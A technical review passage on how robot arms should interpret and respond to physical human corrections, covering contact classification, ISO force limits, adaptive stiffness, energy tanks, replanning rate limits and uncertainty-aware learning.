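Before it learns from a contact, the robot has to decide whether the contact was a correction. Losey and colleagues list several reactions to contact from earlier research: the arm can stop, soften, move in the direction of the force or change the timing of its motion. None of these suits every contact. Stopping makes sense after a bump, but an arm that stops with someone's fingers between two of its links will keep squeezing them. Backing away from the point of contact could squeeze them harder.

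*SafePR* (Mohammad, Habich and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that distinguishes collisions from clamping on a parallel robot, in which several chains of links connect one platform to the base. The robot estimates outside forces from its motor currents and joint positions, and neural networks classify the contact. After a collision the robot retreats from the point of contact, and after clamping it opens the joint that has closed on something.

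In 72 experiments on a real parallel robot, at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second, the system ended each contact in 25 to 275 milliseconds. The forces stayed below the thresholds in ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people. But parallel robots have light moving parts, so a heavier arm with the same reaction time might hit harder.

The system doesn't determine whether someone meant to touch the robot, and neither does the detector of Jaszczuk and colleagues, which distinguishes pushes from loads. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) point to touch sensing as one way to tell intended contact from a collision.

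If the robot may have hit someone, it needs to react within a fraction of a second, but it can take longer to decide whether to change its objective. It could soften at every contact and learn only from forces that last long enough, in a steady enough direction, to look deliberate. However, it would then learn nothing from very short corrections.

### Limits on force, pressure and speed

Even a robot that correctly recognises a correction can hurt the person making it. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements*. Part 1 covers the robots themselves, and Part 2 covers robots installed for a particular job. In February 2025, ISO published the third edition of Part 1 and the second edition of Part 2. The new Part 2 replaced the 2011 edition and incorporated the requirements for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066.

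Part 2 treats hand-guided control, speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting separately. Power and force limiting is the most relevant to someone who pushes a robot arm while it carries out its own plan. The contact limits are in Annex M, which ISO labels informative, meaning it offers guidance but sets no requirements. The annex covers transient contact, such as a brief blow that a hand can recoil from, and quasi-static contact, such as a robot arm pressing a person's hand against a table.

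Pagliarani and colleagues note that industrial limits depend on the body region and cover pressure as well as force. A force of 12 newtons spread over 10 square centimetres of palm produces a pressure of 1.2 newtons per square centimetre, while the same force under an edge of 0.1 square centimetres produces 120. Speed also matters because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. A moving mass of 4 kg carries 0.125 joules at 25 cm per second and 0.5 joules at 50.

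These limits don't apply to an arm that serves coffee at home. Part 2 doesn't cover consumer products, healthcare or service robots to which the public has access. Personal robots come under ISO 13482. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is the final draft of a new edition to replace the one from 2014.

In the example above, a force limit would cap how hard the arm could press on the person, but it would not stop the planned height from swinging up and down.

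### Softening on contact, or cancelling the push

Jaszczuk and colleagues use their push detector to control how firmly the arm holds its course. A gain $\gamma$ scales the force that drives the arm towards its planned motion. The controller updates it a thousand times a second:

$$\gamma_k=\alpha\big(1+\beta(1-\hat y)\big)+(1-\alpha)\gamma_{k-1}$$

Here $\hat y$ is near 1 when the detector recognises a push and near 0 when it doesn't. With $\beta=1.4$, the gain falls towards 1 during a push and rises towards 2.4 afterwards. The small constant $\alpha$, usually 0.05, prevents sudden jumps.

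The controller uses the most cautious of the detector's last 250 outputs, which span about 0.4 seconds, so one wrong output can't stiffen the arm while someone is touching it. The arm can soften late, because the detector takes about a quarter of a second to recognise a push. In tests with three people, the arm was in soft mode for 95.6 per cent of measurements taken during contact, compared with 73.0 per cent with a detector based on force thresholds.

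Jaszczuk and colleagues also ran 45 trials in which someone pushed a real Franka arm by hand while it held a position. The pushes lasted 1.2 seconds on average. The table shows how many centimetres the arm was from its original position after it recovered.

| Load | Always soft | Always stiff | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 500 g | 3.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 900 g | 4.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
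| Average | 3.13 | 1.50 | 0.67 |

Without a load, the adaptive arm did about as well as the stiff one. Its advantage with a load probably came from compensating for the extra weight, which the other two controllers couldn't do. The arm is softened mainly to make it easier to push, which the errors don't measure.

This controller would let someone correcting the robot press the cup down more easily, but it would then undo the correction by returning the cup to within a centimetre of 40 cm. Another part of the system has to use the force of the push to change where the arm goes. In a separate demonstration, Jaszczuk and colleagues used their estimate of the push to switch the arm to a different target.

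Cao and Tang (2026), in *Toward Interaction Dynamics*, designed a controller that resists pushes more completely. It treats a human force as a persistent disturbance, estimates that force from the arm's motion, and applies an equal force in the opposite direction:

$$F=F_{\text{track}}-\hat d$$

where $F_{\text{track}}$ keeps the arm on its path and $\hat d$ is the estimated disturbance. The controller also predicts the arm's motion a tenth of a second ahead.

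In a simulation with a repeated 15-newton push, adding the disturbance estimate reduced the remaining error from 2.73 mm to 0.033 mm. A simpler controller that used the same estimate but did not plan ahead reached 0.035 mm, so nearly all the improvement came from the estimate. On a real UR5e arm carrying a hanging weight of about 1.5 kg, the estimate reduced the average error from 1.505 mm to 0.023 mm across five pairs of runs.

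One person also pushed the real arm by hand. Six pushes of 12 to 24 newtons moved it by only 0.5 to 3.7 mm. The largest errors, 0.9 to 1.8 mm, came when the person let go, because the controller was still opposing a force that was no longer there. The arm took 0.3 to 2.9 seconds to return to within 0.1 mm of its position.

Cao and Tang intend the controller for tasks where the arm should hold its position, and they point out that in hand guiding, the displacement may be the command. Someone trying to lower a cup would find this arm almost immovable. A robot could still use the disturbance estimate to learn from the push, but it would need to allow for error in the estimate. When Cao and Tang hung the weight on the arm, the estimate changed by 1.27 times the measured load, probably because it included friction.

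### Bounding the energy

An arm that changes its stiffness or its plan during contact can add energy to the interaction. Suppose someone holds the cup 12 cm below its planned height while the arm's stiffness is 100 newtons per metre. The virtual spring then stores 0.72 joules. If the controller raises the stiffness to 400 newtons per metre while they hold the cup there, the stored energy rises to 2.88 joules and the force increases from 12 to 48 newtons.

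Passivity rules out an unlimited supply of such energy. A controller is passive if the net work it does on the person never exceeds the energy $E_0$ it had stored at the start:

$$\int_0^T F\cdot v\,dt\le E_0$$

Here $F$ is the robot's force on the hand and $v$ is the hand's velocity. An ideal spring and damper around a fixed position meet this condition, because the spring can return only the energy stored in it and the damper only removes energy.

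For a controller that varies its gain, Jaszczuk and colleagues derive a limit on how fast it may stiffen:

$$\gamma_k\le\gamma_{k-1}+\Delta t\,\frac{\dot x^\top\gamma_{k-1}D\dot x}{\lambda_1V+\epsilon}$$

The numerator is the rate at which damping removes energy. In the denominator, $V$ is an energy-like measure of how far the arm is from its goal, $\lambda_1$ is a scaling factor taken from the damping matrix $D$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The arm is always allowed to soften, but if a person holds it still, $\dot x$ is zero and it is not allowed to stiffen.

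Their controller exceeds this limit for less than 0.03 seconds when it stiffens after a push. They argue that this is harmless because the person has already let go. That is true only if the detector is right, and the arm was not in its soft mode for 4.4 per cent of the contact measurements.

An energy tank enforces a limit directly. It is a number in the controller's memory that represents the energy the robot may still spend. Cao and Tang's controller first calculates the most power it may deliver until the next update:

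$$P_k^{\max}=P_{h,k}+\frac{E_k-E_{\min}}{T_s}$$

Here $E_k$ is the energy in the tank, $E_{\min}$ its lower limit and $T_s$ the time between updates. $P_{h,k}$ is the share of the person's own power that the designer lets the robot reuse. If the force the controller intends to apply would deliver more power than $P_k^{\max}$, the controller scales it down to a force $F_k$ that delivers exactly that much. After each step the controller subtracts the energy it has spent, which guarantees that

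$$\sum_jT_s\max(F_j\cdot v_j,0)\le E_0-E_{\min}+\sum_jT_sP_{h,j}$$

where $E_0$ is now the energy in the tank at the start. For example, a force of 15 newtons on a hand moving at 20 cm per second delivers 3 watts. A tank with 1 joule to spend would last a third of a second, after which the controller could no longer drive the hand. In the default setting $P_{h,k}$ is zero, so the tank never refills, and even ordinary motion gradually empties it.

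The tank would eventually stop a robot that kept driving the cup up and down. However, it covers only the force that corrects the arm's position, not the forces that hold up the arm or turn the gripper, which can also move the person's hand. Cao and Tang ran the tank only in simulation.

Pagliarani and colleagues stress that limiting a robot's energy does not limit the injury it can cause. A spring of stiffness $K$ that stores energy $E$ pushes with a force of $\sqrt{2KE}$. With one joule stored, the force is 14 newtons at a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, but 141 newtons at 10,000. A passive robot therefore still needs separate limits on force and pressure.

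### Limiting how fast the plan changes

A robot can stay within all these limits and still startle someone by changing its plan abruptly. Pagliarani and colleagues argue that sudden replanning and jitter violate people's expectations even when the robot's goal is clear, and that one unexplained lunge may outweigh many uneventful trials. They also recommend building safety limits into the planner, because a filter that acts only when the arm reaches a limit may intervene abruptly.

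The simplest safeguard is to limit how fast the plan can change. If the planned height can change by at most 5 cm per second and the person takes a fifth of a second to react, the plan can move only 1 cm before they respond. The person would then have time to resist even if the robot had badly misjudged the push. The planned height might still swing back and forth, but each swing would be small.

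Limiting how fast the plan can change also slows the robot's response when its inference is correct. Lowering the plan from 40 to 20 cm would take four seconds, and the person might have to hold the cup down for part of that time. The limit should depend on where the hand is, since lowering a cup onto someone's fingers is more dangerous than lifting it away from them. No study described here has measured how quickly a plan can change before the person pushing loses track of it.

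### Why the arm should still push back

Some stiffness in the arm is useful even if softness makes contact safer, because the person can feel what the robot plans to do from the force on their hand. Suppose the person holds the cup at 28 cm and the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre. If the planned height is still 40 cm, they feel an upward force of 12 newtons. If it has changed to 28 cm, they feel no spring force, and if it has changed to 24 cm, they feel a downward force of 4 newtons. In gravity compensation, they would feel no spring force in any of these cases and would have to let go to find out whether the robot had inferred the right height.

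The impedance control that Losey and colleagues use gives this kind of feedback, because the person can move the arm while still feeling it push back. But the person has to work against that resistance, and a tired person may stop sooner. Softening the robot during contact, however, weakens the signal. When Jaszczuk and colleagues' controller lowers its gain from 2.4 to 1, the same gap between hand and plan produces only 42 per cent of the force.

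Resistance alone doesn't make a learning robot easy to understand. In the experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues, both robots pushed back, and participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. The force a person feels reveals only what the robot plans to do at that moment, so they can feel that the cup will stay low here without knowing what the robot will do near the laptop. The robot could show the rest of its path on a screen or describe it aloud. It could also change its plan slowly enough that the person feels the resistance fade and could take that as a sign to stop pushing.

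### Letting uncertainty govern the response

A robot with only a best estimate of the objective acts on a weak guess as firmly as on a strong one. Losey and O'Malley replace the learning rate with the gain of a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements. Leaving out a term for preferences that drift over time, the update is

$$\hat\theta_{\text{new}}=\hat\theta+G\big(\Phi(\xi_h)-\Phi(\xi_r)\big),\qquad G=PH^\top(HPH^\top+N)^{-1},\qquad P_{\text{new}}=(I-GH)P$$

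The matrix $P$ describes the uncertainty about the weights, $N$ describes the noise in people's corrections, and $H$ describes how the features of the correction change with the weights. The gain $G$ is large when the weights are uncertain and the corrections are reliable. As $P$ shrinks, each new correction changes the weights less.

Suppose the only unknown is the height the person wants, so that $H=1$. The robot starts with an estimate of 40 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and it assumes that corrections are accurate to about 5 cm, so the first gain is 0.8. The person wants 20 cm but always corrects only 60 per cent of the gap. Their first press is 12 cm, which lowers the estimate to 30.4 cm. After three presses the estimate is 26.2 cm with a standard deviation of 2.8 cm. The robot is overconfident, because the true value is more than two standard deviations away.

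The filter assumes that people show the robot what they want, apart from random noise. In this example, the formula for $P$ doesn't contain the correction, so the uncertainty shrinks by the same amount whether the person finishes or stops halfway. If the robot knew that the person corrects 60 per cent of the gap, it could set $H=0.6$. The first press would then lower the estimate to 28.2 cm and leave a standard deviation of 6.4 cm. The robot's best guess would be similar, but 20 cm would remain a realistic possibility.

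Losey and O'Malley propose two uses for the robot's uncertainty. During learning, the robot can choose situations where a correction would be most informative, such as a starting point from which its path passes close to a table it is unsure about. When nobody is available to correct it, the robot can plan cautiously. It considers its best estimate and, for each feature, alternatives one standard deviation above and below, then plans for the least favourable of these. In their example, a robot that knew to avoid a laptop but was unsure about a table avoided both.

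The experiments tested the learning method with only simulated people, in 48 scenes. Each correction moved only the point of the path with the largest error, which violated the filter's assumption of random noise. The filter still learned faster than a method that used a comparable learning rate but did not track its own uncertainty. The experiments did not include fatigue or the force of contact.

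Pagliarani and colleagues suggest a similar rule for physical safety. The margin for contact force is

$$\rho_F=1-\frac{F_c}{F_{\max}}$$

where $F_c$ is the contact force and $F_{\max}$ the limit for that situation. The robot should act only if a pessimistic prediction of the margin stays above zero, and otherwise fall back on a safe behaviour. A robot could apply both rules to a push, and lower the cup further only if it is confident that the person wants this and that nobody's hand is in the way.

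### Follow, extend or ask

Suppose the person has pressed the cup from 40 to 28 cm and let go. From earlier corrections, the robot infers that they probably wanted 20 cm but got tired.

Keeping the cup at 28 cm is the most cautious response, because the robot makes no change that the person didn't make, and they can press again. But if they wanted 20 cm, they have to put in more effort or accept a cup 8 cm too high. Losey and colleagues' simulation suggests that following pushes literally takes more corrections than learning the objective. The experiment by Bajcsy and colleagues comes closest to testing this policy with people, since their robot replanned the whole motion but made no allowance for pushes that stop short.

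The robot could instead lower the cup 2 cm at a time, pausing after each step and going back if the person objects. This could save a tired person the remaining 8 cm of pushing, and a wrong guess would at first lower the cup only 2 cm too far. But people may not object to small errors. In the worked model, someone who wanted the cup at 28 cm and ignores errors of up to 4 cm would let it sink to 24 cm before pushing back. If they compared each height only with the last one, they might not notice the drift. The robot therefore needs to set the total change in advance and not treat silence as permission to continue.

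Small steps also have to be reversible. A robot can raise a cup that it has lowered too far, but it can't put spilled coffee back. Jin and colleagues' directional method lets the person reverse a step, but its first steps can be large, and participants tested it in simulation. No study described here has tested small extensions of incomplete physical corrections.

Asking after the person lets go is the most direct way to find out whether they were content or tired. A question such as "Lower still?" takes no force to answer, and the arm can hold the cup at 28 cm while it waits. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend that a robot yield or ask for clarification when its motion can't resolve an ambiguity, but they did not test this. Mehta and Losey's robot asked people to choose between motions, though not in response to a push that had just stopped short. Frequent questions would replace physical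 effort with mental effort, and the cup might reach the table before the person answered.

The best choice depends on how much time the robot has and how much harm a mistake would do. While the person's hand is still on the arm, following the push literally is the safest of the three options, because it keeps the robot from completing a correction the person hasn't finished. After the person lets go, the robot could ask what they want, provided there is time and the answer would change what it does. If it can't ask, small steps are reasonable when the cup has plenty of room and the robot has good evidence that this person usually stops short. Otherwise it should leave the cup at 28 cm.
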